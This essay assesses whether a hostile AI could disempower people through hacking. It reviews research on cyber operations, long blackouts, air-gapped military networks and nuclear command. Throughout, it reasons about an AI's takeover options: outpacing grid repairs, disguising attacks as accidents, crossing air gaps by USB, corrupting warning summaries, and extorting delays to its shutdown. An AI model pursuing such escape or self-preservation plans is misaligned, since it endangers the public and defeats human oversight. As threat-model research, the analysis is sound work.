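Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why cyberattacks often do less damage than people expect. Hackers secretly misuse a system that somebody else designed, much as a spy misuses a job inside a government. They have to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the system and keep that control until they get the effect they want. This limits three things:

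- *Speed* is how quickly an operation goes from its start to its effect.
- *Intensity* is how badly the operation hurts each target and how many targets it reaches.
- *Control* is how far the hackers command the system and the effects they produce through it.

The *trilemma* is that improving one of these usually makes the others worse. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. If they break into more networks to do more damage, somebody is more likely to notice. They can reduce both risks by preparing slowly, as Stuxnet's developers did for about five years, but then they can't respond to a sudden crisis.

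Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews with 23 people there, leaked emails and forensic reports. Ukraine should have been an easy target because Russian spies had penetrated its institutions and many of its factories used Russian technology.

| Operation | Preparation | Immediate result | Strategic value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours, but the vote went ahead | Negligible |
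| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout of up to 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Permanent loss of data, with damage far beyond Ukraine | Measurable and significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption, which the hackers kept under control | Negligible |

The hackers' mistakes support Maschmeyer's theory. In 2016, for example, they wrote software that could have damaged substation equipment, but it failed because they had not noticed that the equipment read network addresses in reverse order. NotPetya did enough harm to affect Ukraine's GDP, but he argues that it became so large because its makers lost control of it.

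The preparation times are less convincing. The 31 months for the second grid attack include the 19 months that led up to the first. If we count only the year between the attacks, the more ambitious one took less time, contrary to the trilemma. Maschmeyer's rule applies when everything else stays the same, but by 2016 the hackers knew much more about power grids. An AI whose copies shared what they learned might improve even faster.

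*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) argues that the theory ignores several key factors. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) replies that the trade-offs always apply, because hacking always depends on secretly exploiting a system. It adds that hacking becomes less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. World takeover is about as important as a goal can be, but it may not be urgent. An AI that nobody suspected could spend years preparing, although the longer it took, the more chances defenders would have to find it.

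### How often hacking has won concessions

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) finds that about 4% of cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 led to political concessions. In those cases, the attacker had usually also used sanctions or military threats.

The 4% figure may understate how well hacking coerces states, because many operations are not meant to win a concession. In version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers publicly known operations between states, about 60% were espionage, 28% were disruption and 11% caused more serious damage. If Valeriano and Jensen's cases had a similar mix, and all the concessions followed disruption or damage, those operations still succeeded only about 10% of the time. Governments may also have made some concessions secretly, but attackers may equally have made secret threats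 that failed.

Hacking might be more effective in a war, when an army is ready to exploit the damage. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) tested this by comparing the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine after 2014, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

Jon Bateman's 2022 study of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine helps explain why hackers struggle to keep up with a war. According to Just Security's summary, Russian cyberattacks became much less sophisticated within weeks, as the hackers used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods. Preparing new attacks takes skilled people and time, and the hackers could not do it as fast as the war required.

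Russia had also tried to coerce Ukraine before invading it. A Carnegie Endowment paper describes nearly a decade of cyberattacks and propaganda meant to wear down the will of the Ukrainian public and government. Ukraine did not give in, and Russia turned to open force in 2022. The paper suggests that Russia's choice of targets was one likely reason the campaign failed, so a better one might have achieved more.

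### The case that hacking matters more than this

David Cattler and Daniel Black's *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar*, published six weeks into the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, argues that Russia carried out a large cyber campaign to help its advancing troops and that many observers overlooked it. Even if they are right, the campaign accompanied an invasion, so it provides little evidence of what hacking can do alone.

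*Cyber persistence theory*, which Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett helped develop, holds that states gain most from constant hacking that is neither war nor coercion. Each theft or act of sabotage is too small to start a war, but together they can shift the balance of power. China, for example, is thought to have developed its J-31 fighter faster by stealing foreign designs.

Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a rival government, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. He concludes that hacking can only erode a rival's strength. A patient AI might find that useful, especially if it was also stealing money and computing power. But erosion would disempower people only if they failed to recover or respond for years, and an AI would need some other means to complete a takeover.

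Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, arguing that the limits on hacking come from the limits of human hackers and that AI could remove many of them. Harvard hosts the paper in its online archive, but the authors work at Cisco, RAND and Dreadnode, a company that builds hacking agents. They wrote it for a conference at MIT and Harvard. Their argument is based on past cases and AI test scores, not on an experiment with a real or simulated country.

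Their main idea is to compare how fast an AI can do damage with how fast people can repair it. People can usually repair the damage from a single cyberattack. But if an AI causes new damage faster than they can repair the old, the system stays broken. An AI could also spend weeks quietly corrupting a company's backups before an attack, so that the company restores false data afterward.

Some damage would take a long time to repair even without further attacks. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory used a cyberattack to destroy a 27-ton generator by connecting it to the grid while it was out of sync with the grid. Replacing one of the largest transformers can take 18 months to three years. But the laboratory tailored its test to one generator, and an attacker would have to do something similar at many working power stations.

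Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence that hackers can strike repeatedly comes from attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023, although Iran had had two years to strengthen its defences. Gartzke's "use and lose" rule therefore has exceptions. However, Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour as a result of these and other attacks. They also say that no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign using AI is publicly known.

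AI would also help defenders find and fix flaws quickly, but Bahrami and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more for now. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything and often need approval before they can use a new tool. This seems plausible for a small water company but is less clear for an army or a large technology company that has much more computing power than the attacker.

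### Hacking joined to force in Caracas

American forces may have combined hacking with physical force when they captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, although the Pentagon has not confirmed that hackers caused the blackout in Caracas. Bahrami and colleagues accept the hacking explanation. They say the operation was well timed and predictable, but that one case isn't enough to establish whether the hackers could do it again. They also conclude that hacking alone would not have been enough, because troops had to capture Maduro.

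The paper describes a similar pattern in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and in an American operation against Islamic State's computer networks in 2016. In both cases, the attacker was far stronger than its opponent and used hacking to support a larger campaign. This fits Gartzke's prediction that hacking mainly helps the side that already has stronger forces.

### Which arguments apply to an AI

A state usually attacks because it wants something from its victim, such as territory or a change of policy. An AI that wants to disempower everyone may have no demands. The table shows which of the sceptics' premises would still matter in that case.

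| Premise | Does it apply to an AI seeking disempowerment? |
|---|---|
| Proving a threat gives away the method | Only if the AI wants to bargain |
| Victims can't give in to an anonymous attacker | Only if the AI wants to bargain |
| Attackers hold back when they have nothing to gain | Less, because the AI gains if people can't resist |
| Each target needs its own preparation | Yes, but copies of the AI could do much of the work |
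| Hackers lose control of large, fast attacks | Yes, but the AI may not care whom it harms |
| Most damage is temporary | Yes, unless the AI can keep undoing repairs |
| Force has to exploit the damage before it is repaired | Yes |

An AI might still want to bargain. For example, it could offer to leave a country's power on if the government left its servers alone. Bahrami and colleagues argue that an AI could make such threats believable by constantly finding new flaws, since it could reveal one as proof and still have others. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of "use and lose".

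But people would also have to trust the AI to keep its side of the deal. Companies often pay ransomware gangs because the ransom costs less than losing the files. People who permanently gave up control would lose far more, and they would have no way to enforce any promise they got in return. Hacking could therefore help an AI win small concessions, such as a few more weeks before a shutdown, even if it could not make people surrender.

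Autonomous hacking agents (HACCAs) would probably help with sabotage much more than with coercion. Just Security suggests that a single HACCA deployment could do the work of an organisation, with many copies attacking an entire industry at once. A state using one could also tolerate losing more footholds, because they would be easier to replace. But the state would still have trouble proving what it could do without revealing its methods, and its victim might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

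An AI would still have to tailor and test each attack, which would limit its sabotage. If it only wanted to cause as much disruption as possible, it could accept losing control of an attack, as happened with NotPetya. But an uncontrolled attack would be a poor way to disable a particular air force.

Whether the damage would still be temporary depends on what happens after a repair. Suppose a country has 1,000 substations, an AI can disable 50 a day, and crews can restore 30 a day.

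- If the AI can disable restored substations again, the number out of service grows by 20 a day. All 1,000 are out after 50 days.
- If crews disconnect each substation from the network as they restore it, the AI can disable each one only once. It has hit all 1,000 by day 20, when crews have already restored 600. They restore the other 400 about two weeks later.

The AI attacks faster than the crews can repair in both cases, but it can keep the power off only in the first. So its success depends on the chance that the same attack works again, as well as on how fast it attacks and how fast the crews repair. Hackers can sometimes return, as they did to Iran's petrol stations, but those attacks were two years apart. An AI would have to return within days, while engineers were looking for it and could switch to manual control. If it destroyed the transformers, it would not need to return for a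 long time, but destroying them is much harder than switching them off.

An AI would need to follow a cyberattack with force at least as much as a state would. A state may need only a short period of confusion to seize an island or capture a president. An AI that wants to disempower people permanently has to stop them from resisting after the confusion ends, which would take robots, weapons or human allies. A brief disruption could still help it escape from a data centre, but people could then hunt for it.

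Attacking before it had such forces could also leave the AI worse off. War on the Rocks reports that players in crisis simulations, including national-security experts, rarely escalate over cyberattacks alone, apparently because they don't want to risk a world war over hacking. Governments would have less reason to hold back against an AI that had no army and ran on servers in their own territory, where they could cut the power without attacking another country. They might be more cautious if the servers were in another country with nuclear weapons, but then that country's army would be protecting the AI, and the takeover would no longer depend on hacking alone.

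## How societies have functioned without power or communications

If an AI could cause damage faster than crews could repair it, it might keep a country's power or phones off for weeks. Storms, accidents and wars have already left whole regions without power or phones for that long. Those cases give some idea of whether people without electricity could still find and shut down a hostile AI's hardware.

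A long blackout could have three different outcomes, which takeover stories can lump together as the end of human resistance. Many people may die. The state may break down, meaning that nobody carries out officials' orders any more. People may also lose the ability to resist, meaning that nobody can find the AI's data centres and cut their power or bomb them. These outcomes can happen separately. For example, a country could lose a tenth of its people and still have a working air force.

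### Outages from 2003 to 2026

The table covers five cases of lost power and two of lost communications.

| Case | People affected | Duration | Deaths | What the authorities could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Northeast and part of Canada, 2003 | About 50 million | Up to 2 days for most | About 90 excess deaths in New York City | Police and fire crews kept working |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | About 3 million | Over 200 days before most had power again | 64 in the first official count; later estimates mostly around 3,000 | US troops and agencies brought in supplies |
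| Texas, February 2021 | More than 10 million | Up to about 4 days | 246 in the official count; about 700 by an excess-death estimate | State troops took people to heated shelters |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About 55 million | About 10 hours, longer in some areas | 8 reported; about 167 excess deaths in Spain | Spain put 30,000 police on the streets |
| Ukraine, winters from 2022 to 2026 | Over 10 million at a time | Hours to days, again and again | No reliable count | The army kept fighting |
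| Tonga, January 2022 (undersea cable) | About 105,000 | 5 weeks on the main island | None known from the loss of the cable | Navy boats checked the outer islands |
| Iran, January 2026 (internet shutdown) | About 90 million | About 3 weeks | Thousands, killed by security forces | Security forces crushed mass protests |

The reported death toll depends heavily on the counting method. An official count usually includes only deaths that a doctor or coroner blames on the disaster. An *excess death* estimate compares how many people died with how many would normally have died in the same period, so it can also include the death of a patient whose ambulance came too late.

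The two methods gave very different results in Puerto Rico. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports that a study for the island's government raised the official death toll from 64 to 2,975, and that a later review of all the estimates put the total between 3,000 and 3,500. A Harvard household survey, which *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* also cites, suggested as many as 4,645. The middle estimates amount to about one death per 1,000 residents. Floods and collapsed buildings caused some of those deaths, so the blackout alone killed fewer.

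Short blackouts have killed far fewer people. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, allowing for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. Portugal had no clear increase. Over the whole week, Spain's estimate fell to 72, with a range that included zero, possibly because the blackout hastened some very frail people's deaths by only a few days. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over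 three days, also with a range that included zero.

*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports an estimate that deaths in New York rose by 28% during the 2003 blackout. The researchers who made the estimate suspected that stopped lifts, closed pharmacies and slower ambulances were to blame. Pumps also stopped sending water to the upper floors of tall buildings. These problems are dangerous for an old person on the twentieth floor, but they would do little to stop soldiers or engineers from working.

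Losing communications caused different problems. After a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only undersea cable to the outside world, its government had to send boats to find out what had happened on other islands. Australia and New Zealand sent aircraft to look for damage, and satellite phones provided a few links abroad until a repair ship fixed the cable. Iran's government cut communications deliberately during protests, but kept enough of its own to direct its forces. Iran's own officials put the death toll above 3,000. The victims were shot, but the shutdown made it harder for protesters to organise and warn each other.

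### The order in which services fail

*What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 study for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, is the most detailed account of a long blackout. It examines what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Some of its figures for batteries and generators may now be out of date, but the order in which systems fail is probably still the same.

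| Service | First hours | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | Digital landlines fail at once. Mobile masts overload within minutes or stop when their backup runs out. | Phones with charged batteries have almost nothing to connect to. |
| Emergency services' radio | Older relay stations last 4 to 8 hours on backup power, and newer digital ones 2 hours. | The network is dead before the army arrives to help. |
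| Water | Pumps stop, and high ground loses its supply. Most backup lasts a few hours. | Toilets block, and the risks of disease and fire grow. |
| Fuel | Petrol stations cannot pump. | Car traffic falls sharply after 24 hours. |
| Hospitals | Generators keep reduced services running. | Medical care collapses within a week without outside help. |
| Payments | Cash machines and card readers stop. | Many banks close after a few days, although banks can still pay each other. |
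| Food | Most food processing stops. | Shop shelves empty within days. |
| Federal government networks | Generators keep them running. | Generators last 2 to 3 days. |

The Iberian blackout matched the first items on this list. Euronews (2025) reported that millions of people could not travel by train or pay by card. The power came back before anyone could see whether the remaining items would happen too.

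Most of the later failures depend on fuel. A hospital with a generator can keep running as long as it receives diesel. Germany's legally required fuel reserves could meet demand even in a long blackout, and workers can fill tankers without electricity because most of the storage tanks are above ground and the fuel flows out by gravity. Getting the tankers to the right places is harder, because roads may be jammed and a hospital that is about to run out may have no way to tell anyone. An attacker could therefore cause more harm by cutting phones and power together than by cutting either alone.

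Petermann and colleagues expected that crisis teams would also be unable to form a shared picture of what was happening, even with satellite links, field cables and amateur radio. They noted that the army's digital radios did not work directly with those of the emergency services. Local officials might still run their towns while the national government knew very little about conditions there.

Petermann and colleagues concluded that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". They based this on an analysis of each service, because the earlier blackouts they drew on had lasted a few days at most. They doubted common predictions that people would panic or turn on each other, and expected a mixture of aggression and cooperation.

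Puerto Rico later faced a harder test, because the hurricane knocked out about 95% of the island's mobile masts as well as its grid. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of 68 hospitals had their power supply back after a month, and that dialysis clinics seemed to lack generator fuel, clean water and working phones. People died as a result, but society did not collapse, partly because ships and planes kept arriving from the mainland, where power and communications still worked. Some dialysis clinics received generators and water filters from there.

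### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. If the whole grid is dead, operators have to carry out a *black start*, which is the process of restoring a grid after it shuts down. It usually works like this:

1. A station that can start by itself, such as a hydroelectric dam or a plant with its own diesel generator, begins to produce power.
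2. Operators send that power along nearby lines to start other stations.
3. They reconnect customers a few at a time, keeping supply and demand almost equal. If they add too many at once, the stations slow down and protective equipment disconnects them, so the operators have to start again.
4. This creates several small working grids, called islands. Operators match their timing and join them to each other or to a neighbouring country's grid.

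Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands (separately powered sections of the grid) were running in Spain by 15:30, although some first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting. *Blackout in Spain* reports that 55% of the national supply was back by 22:55. Operators had restored Portugal's main grid by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by 04:00. The grid beyond the Pyrenees still worked, and being able to reconnect Spain to it helped them.

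The quick recovery also depended on the lack of damage. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on threats to the grid, gave the same explanation for the 2003 blackout at a 2008 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He said protective equipment disconnected the system before anything broke, so operators could restore power within two days.

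Grid operators sometimes cut off customers to protect the rest of the grid. When extreme cold stopped many power stations in Texas in 2021, millions of people sat in freezing homes, partly because the operator had cut power to prevent a total collapse. The operator later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that might have taken weeks to repair.

Physical damage takes longer to fix. Power Magazine reports that Storm Éowyn cut power to 768,000 homes, farms and businesses in Ireland in January 2025 and damaged about 3,000 poles and 900 kilometres of cable. Nearly 39,000 customers were still without power more than a week later, even with crews from Britain and the EU helping.

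Large transformers are a worse problem than poles, because manufacturers often build them to order. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* gives a production time of 12 to 24 months. Utilities keep spares, and the number of spares could determine whether a blackout lasts weeks or years. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* models a once-in-10,000-years solar storm and finds that, if spares equalled a third of the transformers in use, about 1% of people in Europe and North America would lose power for months or years. That is more than 10 million people, but far from a continent-wide collapse. Unlike a storm, an attacker able to break transformers could choose the ones hardest to replace, so the same number of failures might do more harm.

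A black start might give an attacker a good opportunity to strike again, because a small island of supply has little spare capacity. Working the switches by hand would reduce that risk but slow the restart. Digital Substation says that regular practice is critical and that a test every three years is mandatory.

### The claim that a long blackout would kill most people

The best-known predictions of collapse concern an *electromagnetic pulse* (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Congress created Graham's commission in 2001 to study this threat. The commission's *2017 Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) warned that an attack could threaten the survival of most Americans.

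People often attribute to the commission a more specific estimate that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack kills that share of the population, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham thought it was "in the correct range". He added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and suggested that about 30 million could survive in a basically rural economy.

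Critics trace the 90% figure to the novel, for example in a 2017 Wired article. A reply in Israel National News calls this a lie and says that the novelist, William Forstchen, denied it too. According to Power Magazine, the former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there were two estimates of how many people would die, two-thirds of the population and 90%. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another commissioner, Lowell Wood, who said the commission estimated that an outage of over a year would kill tens of millions of people or more. It also quotes the commission's 2008 report as warning, without a number, that "many people may ultimately die".

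Graham defended the 90% figure at the hearing with a rough comparison to an older way of life, without explaining how people would die or what they would do to prevent it. Wood compared a country without power to the America of the 1880s. That America began the decade with about 50 million people, more than Graham's 30 million, but it also had steam trains, horses and a population that knew how to farm. Modern Americans would have to recover those skills while running out of food. The 90% figure is therefore not absurd for a year without any power or outside help, but it is little more than a guess.

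Experts also disagree about whether one nuclear weapon could cause such a blackout. Butt's *The EMP threat* argues that weapons powerful enough to do so are very difficult to build and deliver, and that a small weapon of about one kiloton would produce strong effects only within about 400 kilometres. Radasky and Pry defended the commission, to which both had ties, in *Rebuttal to "The EMP threat"* (2010). EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that the slow part of the pulse would cause regional blackouts but no national grid failure. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objects that EPRI assumed a single weapon and a pulse less than half as strong as Soviet test data imply. This dispute matters little for hacking, which would damage a grid in other ways, but the question of how many people would die if the power stayed off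 applies to hacking as well.

David Denkenberger and his colleagues have studied that question in more detail, mainly by looking at food. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, models how five kinds of infrastructure depend on each other, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. In the model, a cyberattack on the US grid seriously disrupts the food supply, but sharing food fairly might prevent famine. An EMP attack that took the country a year to recover from could cause widespread famine.

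Those two results differ largely because of how long the power is off. Shops have enough food for days and warehouses for longer, so a government that can still move grain by truck has some time to act. After a year, farms would also have gone without the fuel, fertiliser and pesticide needed for a harvest.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, part of Denkenberger's work on worldwide loss of electricity and industry, estimates that protecting the US grid against solar storms and EMP would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids about $100 billion. Protecting them against hackers would cost more, so the paper also recommends backup plans for feeding people. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions might cope with global disasters, reports that areas using little fertiliser and pesticide should keep producing about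 as much food as they do now. A global blackout would therefore affect a smallholder in a poor country much less than someone in a large city.

### Deaths, state breakdown and the ability to resist

Recorded blackouts show that a few hours without power can kill dozens or hundreds of people, and that several months can kill thousands. None lasted a year across a whole country, so the only evidence about that case comes from models and judgement. But deaths alone would not decide a conflict with an AI. Even if Graham were right, 30 million Americans would survive, and far fewer people than that could destroy a data centre, although hungry survivors might not make that their priority.

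None of the governments in the table fell because of an outage. Governments have also survived outages in some countries with worse grids. The IEA counts five nationwide blackouts in Cuba between mid-2024 and September 2025, at least one of which affected about 10 million people, and the government stayed in power through all of them. Nicolás Maduro remained president of Venezuela for almost seven years after the 2019 blackouts, until American troops captured him.

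Ukraine is the best test because Russia was trying to stop the repairs, often bombing power stations and substations again after crews had fixed them. In January 2026, strikes left about half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heating in severe cold, and President Volodymyr Zelensky declared an energy emergency. The government continued the war while moving power between regions on a timetable and opening heated shelters with generators and satellite internet.

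But Ukraine's neighbours sold it electricity, and its allies sent transformers, generators and weapons. Most of the other outages were regional, so people outside the area could send food and repair crews. If an AI attacked every country at once, nobody would have much to spare, and governments might break down as they did not in these cases. So Ukraine's survival doesn't prove that the world would cope. However, the AI would have to stop every country from functioning, and Russia failed to do that to Ukraine even with missiles.

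People could still be able to resist after their government broke down. A military base with its own generators and fuel could act for some time after the civilian phone network failed, and engineers could disconnect a nearby data centre without orders from the capital, but they would have to know that they needed to. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack within a day of the April 2025 blackout, but ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, did not publish its final report on the causes until nearly 11 months after the blackout. An AI that made its attack look like an accident or the work of a rival country might delay resistance more effectively than one that caused a larger blackout.

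Iran's shutdown is the clearest example of how cutting people's communications can help defeat them. The protesters had few other ways to organise, while their opponents had working radios and armed men on the streets. An AI that cut off everyone else's communications and kept its own would have the same advantage in coordination, but it would still need someone or something to use force for it.

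A blackout would also threaten the AI. Its data centres might have diesel generators, but those would need fuel from the same tankers that hospitals were waiting for. The AI could try to leave the power on around its own hardware, but that would make the hardware much easier to find in an otherwise dark country.

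## Isolated military networks and nuclear command

An AI whose data centre still had power during a national blackout would be easy to bomb, so it would also have to disable the armed forces that could bomb it. Armed forces are harder to disable than power companies because they plan to keep fighting after losing their communications and keep some of their most important computers off the internet.

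### What an attacker would have to take away

If an AI cut off every phone and military radio in a country, a pilot who had already been ordered to bomb the data centre it runs in could still do so. Commanders can also give *standing orders*, which tell a unit in advance what to do in particular circumstances. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

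Standing orders help only in situations that someone anticipated. Few armies are likely to have one for bombing a data centre owned by a company from their own country, and a unit without communications may not know which building to hit.

Engineers could also still cut a data centre's power or fibre-optic cables by hand, if they learned that there was a reason to.

Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than needed to destroy one building, so they matter here mainly because a government might use them against an AI that had spread widely, and because an attacker might try to start a nuclear war.

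Governments keep most of the relevant evidence secret, including which networks connect to each other, what flaws their testers have found and how crews check an order. The public evidence is mostly technical descriptions, official audits and a few disclosed faults. Most of it is American, so it may not apply to China or Pakistan. Even the American evidence has large gaps. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) says the Pentagon's auditors are examining the cybersecurity of high-risk nuclear command systems, but some or all of their findings may stay secret.

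### How attackers cross an air gap

People still have to move data in and out of an air-gapped computer, perhaps to install an update or copy out a report. They often use a USB drive, which can also carry malware.

ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, reviewed the 17 known sets of malware built to cross air gaps, which span 15 years. All 17 used USB drives and attacked Windows computers. All were for spying, although at least one also carried out sabotage. Most of them work roughly like this:

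1. The attacker hacks an internet-connected computer used by someone who also has access to the isolated network.
2. Malware on that computer waits for a USB drive and copies itself onto it.
3. The employee plugs the drive into an isolated computer. The malware then runs by itself, using a flaw in Windows, or runs when the employee opens an infected file.
4. The malware hides stolen files on the drive and sends them to the attacker when the employee next uses the connected computer.

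In rarer cases there was no connected computer, and ESET concluded that someone on site had prepared the drive and helped run the attack.

Even an autonomous hacking agent (HACCA) that could break into any connected network would need a person or device on site to cross an air gap. The AI would not always have to recruit a spy, because an employee with access might unknowingly carry in an infected drive, but it would have to wait for that to happen. Researchers have also shown that isolated computers can leak data through sound or radio waves to a nearby receiver, though ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used these methods.

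An attacker who gets malware across an air gap also has little control over it. About half of the 17 sets of malware could only send data out, so the attacker could not give them new instructions. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. This is enough for stealing documents but poorly suited to disabling an air force at a chosen moment. The attacker could program the malware to act on a fixed date, but could not then change the plan or check which copies still worked.

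An AI might try to solve this by sending a copy of itself into the isolated network to make decisions there. A model with 800 gigabytes of weights would not run on an ordinary office computer, so the AI would probably have to send a much smaller and less capable model instead.

This record may make air gaps look stronger than they are, because it includes only malware that somebody found. Security companies discover much malware through reports that their software sends over the internet, which isolated computers can't do. Several of the 17 were active for many years before anyone exposed them. ESET attributes all 17 to the kind of well-resourced group that usually works for a state, so crossing one air gap is probably possible at OC4, though crossing hundreds at once would be far harder.

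The 2024 SANS survey of operational technology showed that many important systems have no air gap. Weapons can also have basic flaws. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that military testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

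These tests are good evidence that some weapons are easy to attack once a hacker can reach them, but weaker evidence that a hacker on another continent could get that access, especially during a war. If every aircraft of one type had the same flaw, an attacker might ground them all. But the attacker would need other flaws for other types of aircraft, and rifles and explosives have no software to attack.

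### How nuclear command works

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry launch orders. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version as a patchwork of more than 250 components built up over decades. It has to meet two competing requirements, that forces can always launch when the president orders it and that they never launch by accident or without that order.

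An American response to a missile attack would have three main stages:

- **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and radars on the ground then track the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system that assesses attacks draws on two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. A hacker who faked a launch on the satellites would therefore have to fake it on the radars too.
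- **Decision.** The president consults advisers and decides what to do. Herbert Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* explains why this may be rushed. A Russian land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, officials have to detect it, work out what is happening and decide whether to launch America's own land-based missiles before losing them.
- **Transmission.** Command centres send the order to missile silos, bombers and submarines over land lines, radio and satellite links.

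Losing one command centre would not stop an order, because there are others in the Pentagon, in Nebraska and on aircraft. One of these aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. In the 1960s, the United States developed a missile that would broadcast launch codes in flight if commanders had no other way to send them.

Submarines are probably the hardest nuclear forces to disable by hacking. They are difficult to find, make their own power and can stay at sea for months. Their weak point is communication. American crews may launch only on the president's order, so an attacker could prevent a launch by cutting every link to them. It would have to block the satellites, ground transmitters and relay aircraft, and keep them all blocked. That still might not stop a British captain, who carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow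 if the government has been destroyed.

### Known weaknesses and modernisation

Age protects parts of the American system, because older equipment often has few connections and little software to attack. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has told the Senate that the cyber threat to NC3 is "fairly minimal". HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that the officials who look after the warheads found that current weapons generally contain little vulnerable computing equipment, but said that weapons arriving after 2030 may contain more. Officials have good reason to sound confident about a system that exists to deter attacks, so outsiders should not rely too heavily on these assurances.

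However, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described several faults in nuclear systems in a 2017 article, *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*. In the 1990s, a flaw in a firewall, a barrier meant to keep outsiders off a network, could have let hackers send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Crews check whether an order is genuine, so getting them to accept a false one would have been harder than sending it, but outsiders still had a possible way into a system that should have had none. In the 2010s, investigators found weaknesses that an attacker could have used to disable nuclear weapons or prevent crews from monitoring them.

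The United States is replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that running and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Cortino and Murphy write that the new communications will rely more on internet-like networks and digital services. The new systems could be faster and have more backup routes, but they would also give hackers more to attack. Martin (2026), in *Air Force Faces Oversight, Acquisition Challenges on Nuclear C2 & Comms System*, reports that the GAO has found problems with how the Air Force oversees and buys its part of the system. In response to such worries, Congress has required yearly assessments of whether NC3 could withstand a cyberattack and ordered an independent review of anything that could lead to an unauthorised launch.

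American policy also limits what AI may do. In 2022, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In a law for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress said that AI should not weaken safeguards such as the need for people to act before a launch. But General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". A president might therefore base the decision on an AI's summary of the warning data, and an attacker who could corrupt that summary might influence the decision without hacking the launch system.

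### Stopping launches, causing one and provoking a war

An AI could have three different aims in hacking nuclear forces. The levels in the table are rough estimates from public descriptions.

| Aim | What the attacker has to do | Estimated level | Control over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all launches | Block every route for launch orders in every nuclear-armed country, and keep them blocked | Beyond OC5 | High, if it works |
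| Cause a launch | Get a false order past every check, or bypass the crew | OC5, perhaps with an insider | Some control over the launch, but little over the response |
| Provoke a war | Make a government believe that a nuclear attack is coming | OC3 to OC5, depending on the crisis | Very little |

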